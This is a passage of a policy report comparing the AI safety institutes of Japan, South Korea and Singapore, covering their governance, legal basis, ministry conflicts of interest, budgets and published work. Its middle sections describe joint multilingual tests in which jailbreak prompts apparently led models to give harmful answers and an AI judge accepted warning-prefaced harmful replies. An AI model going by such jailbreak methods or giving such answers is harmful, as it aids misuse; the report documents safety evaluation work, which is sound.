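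A ministry that hosts an institute could steer it away from awkward subjects or underfund it. It could also give the institute contacts, staff and funds that an independent body would struggle to get. Documented cases support parts of both arguments, but none involves a ministry suppressing a test result.

### Who directs each institute

| | Japan | South Korea | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | IPA | ETRI | Nanyang Technological University |
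| Ministry above the host or funder | METI and the Digital Agency | MSIT | The digital ministry, through IMDA |
| Who appoints the director | Probably IPA | Probably ETRI or MSIT | Probably the university |
| Who sets the work plan | A council led by the Cabinet Office sets policy; the director's steering committee assesses projects | Probably MSIT and ETRI | The centre, in partnership with IMDA |
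| Who controls the money | METI and IPA, plus Cabinet Office project money | MSIT and ETRI | IMDA and the National Research Foundation |
| Legal basis | A government decision, without a law of its own | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Designation by IMDA |

J-AISI gets most of its money through METI and IPA, but its policy comes from elsewhere. The minister in charge of an agency like IPA appoints its head, sets its medium-term goals and approves its plan for meeting them, so METI can influence J-AISI without instructing it directly.

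A council led by the Cabinet Office sets policy, according to an organisation chart that the Japan AI Safety Institute published in July 2026. Its members are twelve ministries and agencies and five research bodies, including IPA itself. J-AISI's director chairs a separate steering committee that assesses projects. In J-AISI's *AIセーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), the secretariat contrasts this arrangement with Britain, where the institute is inside a ministry and one organisation makes both the policy and the technical decisions. In Japan, the Cabinet Office and the other ministries tell J-AISI the government's policy, and J-AISI bases its surveys and draft standards on it. The Cabinet Office therefore leads on policy but has no formal authority over IPA, which runs the institute.

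Haste probably explains much of this arrangement. The government opened J-AISI about a month and a half after then prime minister Fumio Kishida announced it, deputy director Kenji Hiramoto told Mynavi News. That left enough time to add an office to an existing body but not to pass a law creating a new one.

Several of J-AISI's leaders have had a second job. Hiramoto was also running IPA's digital infrastructure centre in February 2026. The director, Akiko Murakami, is an executive vice president and the group chief data officer of the insurer Sompo Holdings. Insurers also have a commercial interest in AI rules, so her job at Sompo is a possible conflict of interest unrelated to METI. Minutes of a government AI strategy panel, published by Japan's Cabinet Office, list her as an IPA official, which suggests that IPA formally appoints her. At the panel's April 2026 meeting, she sat with executives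 of the AI companies ABEJA and Sakana AI and the president of Sakura Internet, whose data centres METI subsidises.

The chain of oversight is shorter in South Korea. MSIT oversees ETRI, which houses the institute, and the institute's budget comes from the ministry's safety and trust funds. Asia Business Daily reported that the institute's position inside ETRI was already causing problems when it opened, chiefly a shortage of staff. MSIT also buys the state's processors and runs the contest to build a domestic model, so the same minister is responsible for the tests and for many of the models that need testing.

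Singapore's centre has some distance from the government because a university hosts it. Its executive director, Lam Kwok Yan, has a university career that does not depend on one grant. But IMDA designated the centre as the safety institute, works with it as a partner and pays part of its grant. The other funder, the National Research Foundation, is part of the Prime Minister's Office, and the prime minister chairs the council that promotes the use of AI. IMDA also organises some safety work itself, including a red-teaming challenge that J-AISI joined in January 2026. The same two funders will probably decide whether to renew the centre's grant when it ends in 2027.

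### The legal footing

Japan's AI Act passed on 28 May 2025 and came fully into force on 1 September, according to Japan's Cabinet Office. Its main aim is to promote AI. It created an AI strategy headquarters made up of the prime minister and every other minister. It requires companies to cooperate with the government's measures but sets no penalty for those that refuse. Under Article 16, the government collects information on AI, analyses cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and responds with guidance, advice or information.

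A Cabinet Office working group noted in November 2026 that some companies had not cooperated with Article 16 investigations, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026). It did not name the companies or the investigations.

In its April 2026 plan, Japan's Cabinet Office wanted J-AISI to give technical advice in these investigations on risks such as deepfakes, intellectual property breaches, and discrimination in schools and hiring. The government would keep the power to investigate.

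J-AISI still lacks a law that sets out its duties and independence, although Japan's AI Act may support the kind of work it does. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) credits the Act with giving "legal footing" to the establishment of J-AISI. However, the institute had already been open for fifteen months when the Act passed, and the Cabinet Office's official summary does not list it among the Act's measures.

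South Korea gave its institute a firmer legal basis. The AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed on 26 December 2024, provides for an AI Safety Institute, according to the OECD. The act, which combines 19 earlier bills, also supports the AI industry with research money, data infrastructure and help for start-ups, and sets duties on transparency, safety and accountability for high-risk and generative AI. Here too the institute came before the law, having opened a month before the vote.

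Although the institute has a place in the law, it is not a regulator. At its opening, the first director, Kim Myung-joo, promised "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency". He also said it would make sure that South Korean AI companies faced no obstacles when they expanded abroad. This is a reasonable service, since companies have to meet foreign rules, but it also commits the institute to helping the companies whose models it tests.

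Further changes to the institute's status would probably come through the same Act. On 6 November 2026 the government's AI strategy committee decided that ministries should consider amending the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before proposing new ones, according to OhmyNews' *쏟아지는 AI 입법에... 정부, 일관된 '입법 틀' 마련* (2026). The Act doesn't cover defence and national security, and the committee wants separate laws for them. MSIT justifies its frontier model partly on security grounds, so some uses of that model could fall outside the Act if officials treat them as national security.

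The committee also sorted 274 of the AI bills that legislators had introduced since 2024. Of these, 157 would develop AI or spread its use, 102 would prevent misuse, and 15 would make AI safer and more trustworthy. The count suggests that legislators have paid more attention to people who misuse AI than to faults in the systems, though it is a weak measure of priorities because one serious bill can matter more than many minor ones.

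Singapore relies on voluntary measures, including IMDA's guidance and its AI Verify toolkit. The Digital Trust Centre has no legal power to require a company to hand over a model. It became the safety institute by designation, so the government could presumably give the role to another body without a vote in parliament. This makes the institute easy to adapt as the technology changes, but gives it little protection if its findings become unwelcome.

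### Japan's plan for compulsory powers

Japan is moving away from a purely voluntary system. The working group's outline of 18 November 2026 listed five matters for a revised AI law:

- a duty on providers of high-performance AI to take safety measures
- a duty to report serious harm and answer the government's requests for information
- powers for the government to recommend changes and then order them
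- penalties for ignoring a request for information or an order
- a larger role for J-AISI

The draft that officials presented a week earlier did not include the last item. The outline covers risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear terrorism, and it applies to foreign services with enough users in Japan.

A government panel outlined the bill on 27 November, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*. Officials would first recommend a correction, and would order one only if the company ignored the recommendation without good reason. Companies would be penalised for defying the order or refusing to report, but not for the original safety failure. The Japanese business newspaper Nikkei put the maximum fine at ¥100 million (about $627,000), though the outline contains no figure, according to Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas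 de IA* (2026). Officials have not decided whether to seek a power to inspect companies' premises.

J-AISI might carry out the technical investigations. That would bring it much closer to enforcement, since its findings could lead to an order and then a fine. It would also give J-AISI a way around the refusals under Article 16. But developers might then share less voluntarily, because anything they disclosed could become evidence against them. Britain has so far made the opposite choice. Its institute has no legal power to compel access and depends on developers' goodwill, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), which describes that model as under threat.

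The working group has kept the promotion of AI as the law's main aim. It said that regulating AI development and use in themselves would be inappropriate and that the policy of encouraging both did not need to change. Before drafting the outline, it heard from six companies. One was SB Intuitions, an AI developer owned by SoftBank, which also helped to found Noetra, the company behind METI's domestic foundation model. SB Intuitions asked the government to limit reporting to what it needed and to cover foreign services as well. The outline contains similar points, but this is weak evidence that subsidised companies shaped the law, because Anthropic and Google made some of the same requests and governments normally consult the companies they plan to regulate.

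### The risk of steering and starvation

METI has a conflict of interest because it is paying for Noetra's foundation model and also oversees J-AISI's host agency. The Cabinet Office wants J-AISI to start testing frontier models for dangerous misuse. If J-AISI tested Noetra's model and found that it helped users to plan a cyberattack, publishing the result would embarrass METI. The ministry would not need to forbid publication, because a director who depended on it for next year's funding might decide to test something else.

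MSIT faces the same problem with its model contest, because a bad safety result for a winner would call the ministry's choice into question.

The wording of J-AISI's purpose is one clear sign that AI promotion has shaped it. The official summary of the AI Act gives the government's goal as making Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI. In April 2026 the Cabinet Office proposed almost the same wording for J-AISI's purpose, and by 21 May Murakami was presenting it as the institute's purpose in the slides 村上 (2026), *JAI-Trust*. The slides list J-AISI's roles with the spread of trustworthy AI products first, Japan's competitiveness second, and the prevention of threats to the public and the state third.

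The Cabinet Office, rather than METI, exercised this influence, and it did so openly. The wording may also matter less than the institute's work. J-AISI's English overview of July 2026 does not use that wording and describes the institute's role as supporting the safe and secure use of AI.

The United States is a stronger case. Its institute is inside the Commerce Department, which promotes American business, and in June 2025 it was renamed and given a new focus on competitiveness and national security. According to Japan's Cabinet Office, its new tasks include assessing hostile countries' AI systems and how widely people use foreign AI. A new government changed the institute's direction because it had different priorities, without needing to hide a bad test result. An institute that no law protects is exposed to such a change whichever ministry hosts it.

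The evidence that J-AISI has been starved of staff and money is harder to interpret. In its January 2026 plan for strengthening the institute, METI itself described J-AISI's staff and budget as weak since its foundation. The ministry was asking for money, so it had reason to stress the weakness, but it would probably not have asked if it wanted J-AISI to stay small. The Cabinet Office blamed the shortage for J-AISI's narrow output. J-AISI had written safety guides for companies but had not checked models for backdoors (hidden ways for an attacker to control a system) or for attempts to manipulate users' opinions.

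The Cabinet Office found another weakness that has little to do with METI's interests. Japan's national research institutes have expertise in AI safety, but J-AISI mostly uses their results and has not come to direct their work. Twelve ministries sit on its council, and its research partners answer to several of them, so J-AISI has little authority over any participant. Ordinary bureaucracy explains this as well as a ministry's deliberate effort to weaken J-AISI would.

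South Korea's institute has a small testing team and few servers compared with the processors that the state buys for AI developers. This may be because MSIT, the ministry that promotes the industry, neglects safety. It may also be because the institute is new, offers limited pay and belongs to ETRI, a research body that sets its own hiring rules. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing how much money and how many posts the institute requested, and how much MSIT and ETRI refused.

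An AI safety institute can be large even when its host ministry promotes technology. The British institute has the most staff and the closest access to frontier models, and it belongs to such a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It had strong support from the prime minister at the start, which may matter more than which ministry hosts it.

### What a promoting ministry can offer

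J-AISI benefits from METI's contacts with the companies that build and use AI. By March 2026, more than 30 organisations had joined its working group on AI safety in business, which has subgroups on robots, health care, data quality and conformity assessment (checking whether a product meets a standard). About ten companies joined another group to improve J-AISI's testing tool. J-AISI wants the business group to make it easier for industry to adopt AI, and companies may well join for that reason. A body known mainly for enforcement would probably attract fewer companies.

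Support from the top of government has also helped J-AISI, a small institute, build a relationship with a leading foreign developer. On 29 October 2025 J-AISI signed an agreement with Anthropic to share information on evaluations and develop tools for measuring models' abilities and risks. That same day, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, met Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, with Murakami present. Takaichi thanked him for the company's cooperation with J-AISI and said she hoped for more investment in Japan.

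The agreement's published terms do not guarantee access to models before release. The LDP wanted foreign developers to commission J-AISI to test their models in advance, so cooperation has not yet gone as far as the party hoped.

Guidance from a ministry may also carry more weight with companies. METI and the communications ministry publish Japan's main AI guidelines for business, and J-AISI and METI jointly serve as secretariat for the expert group that revises them. J-AISI's own testing guides build on these guidelines, so companies that already follow the guidelines can find J-AISI's tests through them. Membership figures do not measure how many companies use the tests, however, and the refusals under Article 16 show that some companies will not cooperate even when a government has good relations with industry.

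In South Korea, 24 companies, universities and other institutions joined the institute's consortium on its first day. Kim told reporters that its members would share solutions so that safety rules did not become obstacles. The consortium gave the eight-person institute immediate access to outside expertise, but also made it partly dependent on organisations with an interest in lenient rules.

### The proposal for joint control

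On 19 December 2025 an LDP committee proposed that the Cabinet Office join METI as a supervising ministry for J-AISI's work, and that both pay the institute stable operating grants. The LDP's *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025) argues that the institute was about to receive more work and needed permanent staff and secure funding. The committee did not argue that METI had a conflict of interest.

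Joint control would still reduce METI's influence. A second ministry could object if METI tried to block a test, and a second grant would make it harder for either ministry to punish the institute by cutting its budget. The Cabinet Office does not award the grants for chip factories or the contract for the domestic model, so it has less to lose from a bad test result.

But the Cabinet Office promotes AI too. When one of its officials set out the government's expectations of J-AISI in March 2026, he started with Japan's low use of AI. In 2024, 27 per cent of people in Japan used generative AI, compared with 81 per cent in China and 70 per cent in the United States, according to the Cabinet Office. In December 2025, Takaichi gave the ministers for AI strategy and for industry the joint task of expanding J-AISI, and in the same instructions she told the industry minister to develop the domestic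 foundation model. Two ministries with similar goals may check each other on procedure, but they might both want to avoid the same embarrassing result.

The government has not adopted the proposal in law. In April 2026 the Cabinet Office wanted to consider joint control and stable funding by the end of spring, and noted that joint control would need a change in the law. In July the cabinet approved an AI plan that includes a promise to strengthen J-AISI drastically, according to Jiji Press' *サイバー攻撃対策「不断に強化」* (2026). J-AISI's organisation chart that month still placed its secretariat under METI and the Digital Agency. The five matters in November's outline include a larger role for J-AISI, but not joint control or operating grants.

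The government plans to submit the bill to the 2027 ordinary session of the Diet after a public consultation, so it could still add a change in who controls J-AISI or propose one in a separate bill. Operating grants are set in the budget and could come sooner. If the bill passes before either happens, J-AISI may have to investigate companies for the government while still depending on one-off project money and on a host agency that answers to METI.

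## What the institutes have published and tested

J-AISI has mostly published guides for companies, along with a free testing tool. The Korean AISI has run experiments on AI agents and published forecasts and translations, and Singapore's institute led a test of two models' safeguards in ten languages. None of the three is known to have tested a frontier model before its release, which is what the British institute is best known for.

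### J-AISI's guides and testing tool

J-AISI's main publications are two guides for companies that build or supply AI systems. One lists what to check when evaluating a system's safety, and the other explains how to run a red-teaming exercise. J-AISI says it revised both in March 2025. The revised evaluation guide adds test items for systems that handle more than text. J-AISI also added detailed procedures to the red-teaming guide after trying the method on a prototype.

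Companies still needed specialist knowledge to turn the guides into test questions, so in September 2025 J-AISI released an open-source tool with ready-made test items and data. A company can run it as it is or adapt it to its own system. The companies in J-AISI's task force then compared the tool with their own problems, and J-AISI plans to draw up specific improvements from fiscal 2026.

Later guides deal with data quality, responding to AI incidents and the job of a chief AI officer. The chief AI officer guide, from March 2026, is closer to management advice than to safety research, since it covers procurement, training and the return on AI investment. J-AISI says users find safety work easier to understand when it comes with advice on using AI. That may be true, but writing management manuals leaves a small staff less time for testing.

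The four subgroups of J-AISI's business working group choose practical cases, try out evaluations on them and report the results twice a year. In October 2025, J-AISI also started a project with Japanese developers to build shared safety benchmarks, and its subcommittees spent the rest of the fiscal year on design policies and sample data. In slides from May 2026, more than two years after J-AISI opened, its director, 村上, still presented Japanese benchmarks for generative AI as something to be built.

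J-AISI may have had more influence on technical standards. Its staff serve as secretaries for Japan's side of the international standards committee on AI and chaired the committees that drafted two Japanese standards. A few people can shape a standard that thousands of companies later follow, though nobody can measure its effect until companies adopt it.

### Agreements with AI companies

J-AISI and its South Korean counterpart have both gained formal links with leading American developers.

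| Public body | Company | Date | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-AISI | Anthropic | October 2025 | Exchange information and good practice on evaluation methods |
| J-AISI | OpenAI | May 2026 | Explore cooperation on evaluation, benchmarks and cybersecurity |
| Korean AISI | OpenAI | June 2026 | Share evaluation methods and benchmarks for high-risk fields |
| MSIT, with a role for the Korean AISI | Anthropic | 2026 | Cooperate on safety evaluation of models and agents, and on cybersecurity |

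Japan AISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI have modest terms. Its *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025) summarises the Anthropic agreement as an exchange on "methods for companies to evaluate capabilities, limitations, and risks", which leaves the evaluating to the companies. The OpenAI agreement is looser, with the two sides agreeing only to exchange views and look for ways to cooperate, according to Japan AISI's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました。* (2026).

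In April 2026 Japan's Cabinet Office listed testing new products from companies with such agreements as a future activity for J-AISI, so this testing had evidently not begun. J-AISI's overview of July 2026 covers guides, working groups and international meetings, but no evaluation of a company's unreleased model. J-AISI could have run a confidential test since then, but the public would have no way to know what it covered or whether the developer changed anything.

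South Korea's agreement with OpenAI was the company's fourth with a national safety institute, after the US, Britain and Japan, according to DigitalToday. The two sides agreed to exchange technical information for tests that reflect Korean language and society, an area where a domestic institute has an advantage. They left the specific tasks and schedule for later talks.

The Anthropic agreement is more concrete, since it includes red teaming autonomous agents and searching for vulnerabilities in the financial sector. DigitalToday's *Science ministry, Anthropic sign MOU on global AI safety and security* reports that Anthropic had opened its South Korean office the day before, and that one of its executives called the country one of the company's most important markets in the region. A developer can have commercial reasons to sign, so a signature alone is weak evidence that it will open its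 models to testers.

### The Korean AISI and the domestic models

Some of the Korean AISI's published work is commentary on AI safety rather than testing. For its third quarterly forecast, it extracted keywords from news coverage from November 2025 to January 2026 and calculated how closely they were connected. According to Korea AISI's *제3차 AI 안전 예측 보고서 발간* (2026), "regulation" ranked first on two measures, and experts then wrote three future scenarios. The keyword analysis measures what journalists wrote about, which may differ from the risks that matter most.

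In March 2026 the institute also published an official Korean edition of the 2025 International AI Safety Report, with added examples of South Korean law and technology. A newer edition was already out in English by then. The translation is useful to officials and companies that don't read English easily, and it probably cost little.

Korea AISI has published less about its security work. In January 2026 about 30 of its researchers met 11 American officials and scientists for four days to discuss how AI could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The institute's *인공지능안전연구소와 미국 전문가, CBRN 분야 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026) describes an "AI risk map" that it is using to identify new threats. Publishing detailed results in this field could help an attacker, so a short public record does not prove that the institute has done little.

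There is no public evidence that the institute tests the models that MSIT pays companies to build. In August 2026, MSIT scored the second stage of its contest, with 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert judgement and 25 for users. OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로* reports that the experts credited LG AI Research with good management of AI risks, and that its model ranked ninth in the world on a measure of avoiding invented answers. Safety therefore had some weight in the scoring, but it had no separate score, and the article does not mention the institute.

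A safety score could have affected the result. MSIT eliminated the start-up Motif Technologies despite its strong benchmark results (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*), so the other 60 points clearly mattered. MSIT expects to choose two finalists in February 2027 and start its separate frontier programme in March (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). The institute would need to test the models before those dates to influence either decision.

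### Singapore's toolkits and research agenda

Singapore's testing tools come mainly from IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation. Moonshot, an open-source toolkit for companies that is newer than AI Verify, sends sets of test prompts to a language model and scores its answers. Singapore's institute also used Moonshot for the international network's joint tests and made the test data available there.

IMDA has also tried to create a market for testing. It is using its Global AI Assurance Pilot to study how to test generative AI applications, and the digital ministry hopes the results will shape future standards and help independent testing firms grow, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*. If the market develops, companies rather than the state will pay for much of the testing.

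In 2025 Singapore hosted a conference at which more than 100 people from universities, companies and governments agreed on priorities for technical safety research. The resulting Singapore Consensus groups the work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. The organisers treat it as a living document, according to Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on "Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages"*, and a second edition followed in 2026. The Consensus comes with no funding, so its effect depends on whether research funders follow it.

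In Singapore's 2026 red-teaming challenge, testers from 14 Asia-Pacific countries checked AI applications for data leaks in English and regional languages. They found inconsistent security and inadequate protection in languages other than English, according to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

The Digital Trust Centre shares this work with IMDA, so its own part is hard to isolate. The institute's clearest contribution is leading the joint tests.

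### Testing two models in ten languages

The network's second joint exercise, which it first reported in February 2025, examined whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

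They started with 699 English prompts from existing benchmarks.

| Type of harm | Prompts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules) | 251 | Meta |
| Privacy | 148 | MLCommons, an industry consortium (100); Japan's NII (48) |
| Intellectual property | 100 | MLCommons |
| Violent crime | 100 | MLCommons |
| Non-violent crime | 100 | MLCommons |

The institutes translated the prompts, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the results. This produced more than 6,000 new prompts, although some languages, such as Cantonese, got only part of the set. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. A third AI model then judged whether each answer was acceptable. Human reviewers from the participating institutes judged the answers again, and their verdict counted where the two disagreed.

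On average, 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's were acceptable. The institutes did not say which model got which score, so a company could not use the result to choose between them. Both models did slightly worse in languages other than English, but the scores in every language were within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English score.

Jailbreaking was the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. On privacy, by contrast, English scored about 8 per cent below the best language for one model and 14 per cent below for the other.

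The AI judge was least reliable in Japanese, where it disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of answers, compared with 15 per cent in Telugu, 10.6 per cent in Mandarin and 6.7 per cent in Korean. Most often, they disagreed because the judge accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair, and the model explained what the test required and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer, but the human reviewer rejected it because it helped with an invasion of privacy. Testing in Japanese with this judge therefore still needs paid human reviewers.

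The results are only indicative because the institutes ran the tests once in each language, used few reviewers and often left foreign names and references in the prompts. In the jailbreak tests, they also put the system's instructions and the user's prompt in one message, which made it harder for a model to determine which to follow.

Singapore led this exercise, while Japan ran its own test on the Japanese prompts and Australia did the same for Mandarin. Other accounts describe the leadership differently. Australia's Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names Singapore, Japan and the UK as joint leaders, and Japan's Cabinet Office lists leading the network's joint-testing track among J-AISI's main achievements. The most likely reason is that the wider exercise also had a cybersecurity part, with more than 130,000 prompts and 40 agent tasks.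 The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes this part alongside the language tests.

### From chatbots to agents

The network tested AI agents in its third exercise. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cyberattacks. In Singapore's part, two agents each attempted 156 tasks in nine languages, using simulated tools such as email and banking services. They passed about 46 and 23 per cent of the tasks on average, according to Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*.

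These pass rates are far below those of the chatbot test, but they partly measure competence. An agent could fail a harmless task by using a tool wrongly, and about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks in English failed during execution. The two AI judges disagreed with the human reviewers on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, which was more often than the judge in the language test had.

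In an additional experiment of its own, the Korean AISI ran one agent at eleven settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and repeated each run five times. Temperature made no significant difference, which could save other testers from repeating similar tests at many settings. The institute also compared six other models and found that larger ones were usually safer, except for one model in the fraud tests.

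South Korea and Singapore later ran their own test of whether agents leak data during 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer service. According to Singapore AISI's summary, an agent can finish a job correctly and still mishandle the data, so checking only the result would miss the failure.

### The Cabinet Office's assessment of J-AISI

On 7 April 2026, Japan's Cabinet Office concluded that J-AISI lacked the staff and money to build evaluation tools or run evaluations, and had produced only safety guides for companies. This is the harshest official assessment of any of the three institutes. Contractors and NII supplied the testing tool and the Japanese-language safety data that J-AISI shared abroad.

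The Cabinet Office wrote this in a paper arguing for a stronger institute, so it had a reason to stress the weaknesses. But the government was also admitting that a body it had founded two years earlier fell short. J-AISI's March 2026 report is consistent with that assessment, since it lists the ability to run evaluations as a future goal.

J-AISI took part in the joint tests, ran the Japanese prompts itself and worked on international standards, so the assessment goes too far in implying that it only wrote guides. But it lacked the capacity to examine the newest models on its own.

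Money is only part of the explanation. J-AISI decided at the start not to do its own research and development. It also blames its structure, saying that its partner organisations have different rules and systems for handling information and that its many layers of oversight make quick decisions difficult. More staff would not solve these structural problems unless the government also simplified the institute.

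The ten-language test needed little computing power. At two bytes per parameter, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 takes up 54 gigabytes, which fits on one modern processor. Most of the effort went into translation and review, and the report lists 46 contributors. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, cited the exercise in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, a paper on testing for weapons and cyber risks in several languages. The paper also cites IMDA's earlier red-teaming challenge as evidence that models have cultural blind spots.

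In a smaller example, J-AISI collected known attacks on AI systems from academic papers and published a summary in March 2025. Japan's communications ministry then used the summary as reference material for its committee on AI security. Other organisations used the work in both cases, but neither case proves that a developer fixed a model as a result.

This kind of work does not address the Cabinet Office's criticism. The ten-language test used models that anyone could download and prompts that were already public. To find out whether an unreleased frontier model could help someone build a biological weapon, J-AISI would need biology specialists, secure computers and access to the model. Under the Cabinet Office's roadmap, J-AISI would build a test environment in fiscal 2026 and be evaluating such risks by fiscal 2028.

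### Judging adequacy from published work

Governments have no common measure of a safety institute's effect. Counting publications would give the leaflet summarising J-AISI's two guides the same weight as a test in ten languages. Dividing that count by the budget would favour institutes that write short documents. Better measures would include how many models an institute tested before release and how many faults developers fixed because of its work, but developers often keep both confidential.

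Published work is better evidence of the institutes' minimum abilities than of their limits. The joint tests show that Singapore's institute can organise a large evaluation across several countries, that the Korean AISI can design and run its own experiments on agents, and that J-AISI can run a test designed by others. They do not show that any of the three could find a dangerous ability that a frontier developer had missed.

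Gaps in an institute's work are informative when its government has publicly promised that work. Japan's Cabinet Office found that J-AISI was not performing tasks the office believed a national institute should perform. No comparable official assessment is available for South Korea or Singapore, so J-AISI may look worse partly because Japan's government is more candid. Even a missed target would not show how much money an institute needs, because its structure, difficulty in hiring or a developer's refusal to share a model can also cause it to fall short.

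## Arguments about how much governments should spend on safety

People who want governments to spend more on AI safety disagree about how to work out the right amount. Some researchers want a fixed share of AI research budgets to go to safety. Japanese officials cite the danger of cyberattacks, and all three governments expect safety work to help companies adopt AI. People who think small budgets are enough can argue that the strongest models are foreign and that the British and American institutes already test them.

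### A third of AI research budgets

On 24 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley Park summit, leading academics asked companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research and development money on safety and ethical use (Insurance Journal, 2023). They included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop modern neural networks and had earlier argued for a ratio as high as one to one, according to The Logic.

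A week after the appeal, a statement from IDAIS (2023), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, called on leading AI developers to spend the same third on safety. It also called on governments to fund safety research at universities and non-profits "in at least the same proportion".

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; final version in Science, May 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. They argued that developers can make models more capable partly by adding computing power, but that safety problems need dedicated research. They cited an estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety. The one-third figure is a judgement about priorities, as they did not derive it from a list of projects and their costs. They also wanted national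 oversight bodies to have far more money and talent than almost any government then planned.

Bengio has kept pressing governments, and in November 2025 he called state investment in research on AI risks the "most important project for the future of humanity" (Hersey 2025, *Govt action on AI risks is humanity's most important project, Bengio says*). But the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which he chairs, makes no specific policy recommendations (Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio*). The one-third share for safety therefore remains a proposal by individual scientists.

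It would mean very large increases in all three countries:

| | Yearly AI money, without most chip support | A third of it | Compared with current safety money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | ¥940.7bn | ¥313.6bn | 36 times |
| South Korea, 2027 | ₩6,176bn | ₩2,059bn | 75 times |
| Singapore | S$210m | S$70m | 7 times |

For Japan, a one-third share for safety is calculated from the Cabinet Office's count of AI spending in two budgets, which includes money for using AI as well as for research. For South Korea, it is calculated from the spending on performance and safety that Lee Ju-hee used to get a ratio of 224 to 1. If the 3.85 trillion won for computing is excluded, a third would be about 775 billion won, 28 times current safety spending. For Singapore, the calculation uses the country's AI research plan plus the Digital Trust Centre's grant.

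One reply is that chip factories cost far more than testing laboratories and also secure supplies, so nobody should expect the two budgets to be similar. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* describes computing and chip manufacturing as part of AI's "physical backbone" and links them to economic security. The argument is a good answer to anyone who divides Japan's ¥10 trillion framework by J-AISI's budget, but it does not answer Bengio and colleagues, who asked for a third of AI research money for safety and did not mention factories.

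A better objection to their proposal is that the money would be hard to spend. The Korean AISI had 8.9 billion won in 2026, and 2,059 billion won is more than 230 times as much. But Bengio and colleagues did not want it all to go to one institute. They suggested research grants, prizes and advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product if someone develops it.

Another problem is that a ministry could meet a one-third target for safety spending by renaming existing projects. In fiscal 2024 Japan put medical language models and fish farming under a heading for the safety of generative AI. Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that safety research is hard to tell apart from capabilities research, and that genuine safety work can also make models more capable.

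Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, applies the idea of a fixed share to computing power. In his model a company starts with 50 per cent of its computing in capability research, 5 per cent in safety research and 45 per cent in serving customers. Moving computing from customers to safety early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the starting risk is lower. The starting risks are assumed, so the results do not estimate the real danger.

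Gan's starting point of five per cent is still a useful comparison for a state that buys processors. South Korea bought 13,136 with its 2025 supplementary budget. Five per cent of those would be about 660, while the Korean AISI has roughly 40.

Economists have also based estimates on the value of the lives at risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from people's willingness to pay $100,000 each to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death, which values a life at $10 million. If the risk falls within the next two decades, this could justify spending 5 per cent of GDP a year. In most versions of his fuller model, the justified spending is at least 1 per cent. Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) that the right number was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

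One per cent of GDP would be 740 to 985 times what Japan, South Korea and Singapore each spend on AI safety, and more than each spends on chips and AI. But Jones's result depends on how much the money reduces risk, which nobody has measured. The result also applies poorly to a small country. If South Korean research made AI safer for everyone, South Koreans would pay the whole cost but make up about 0.6 per cent of the people who benefited. Each government therefore has a reason to let others pay, and the usual remedy is a joint commitment.

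Basing a budget on the tasks an institute must do avoids most of these difficulties. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year, mainly so that the government can understand and respond to AI systems that do AI research. Japan, South Korea and Singapore together spend about that much on safety each year.

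None of the three governments has published a comparable cost estimate. It would list the tests each institute wants to run and the staff, computing and access each test requires. Research funders could add the number of sound safety proposals they rejected for lack of money. If the total cost came to tens of billions of won in South Korea, a target of 2,059 billion and the present 27.4 billion would both be hard to defend.

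### Testing the models that the state pays for

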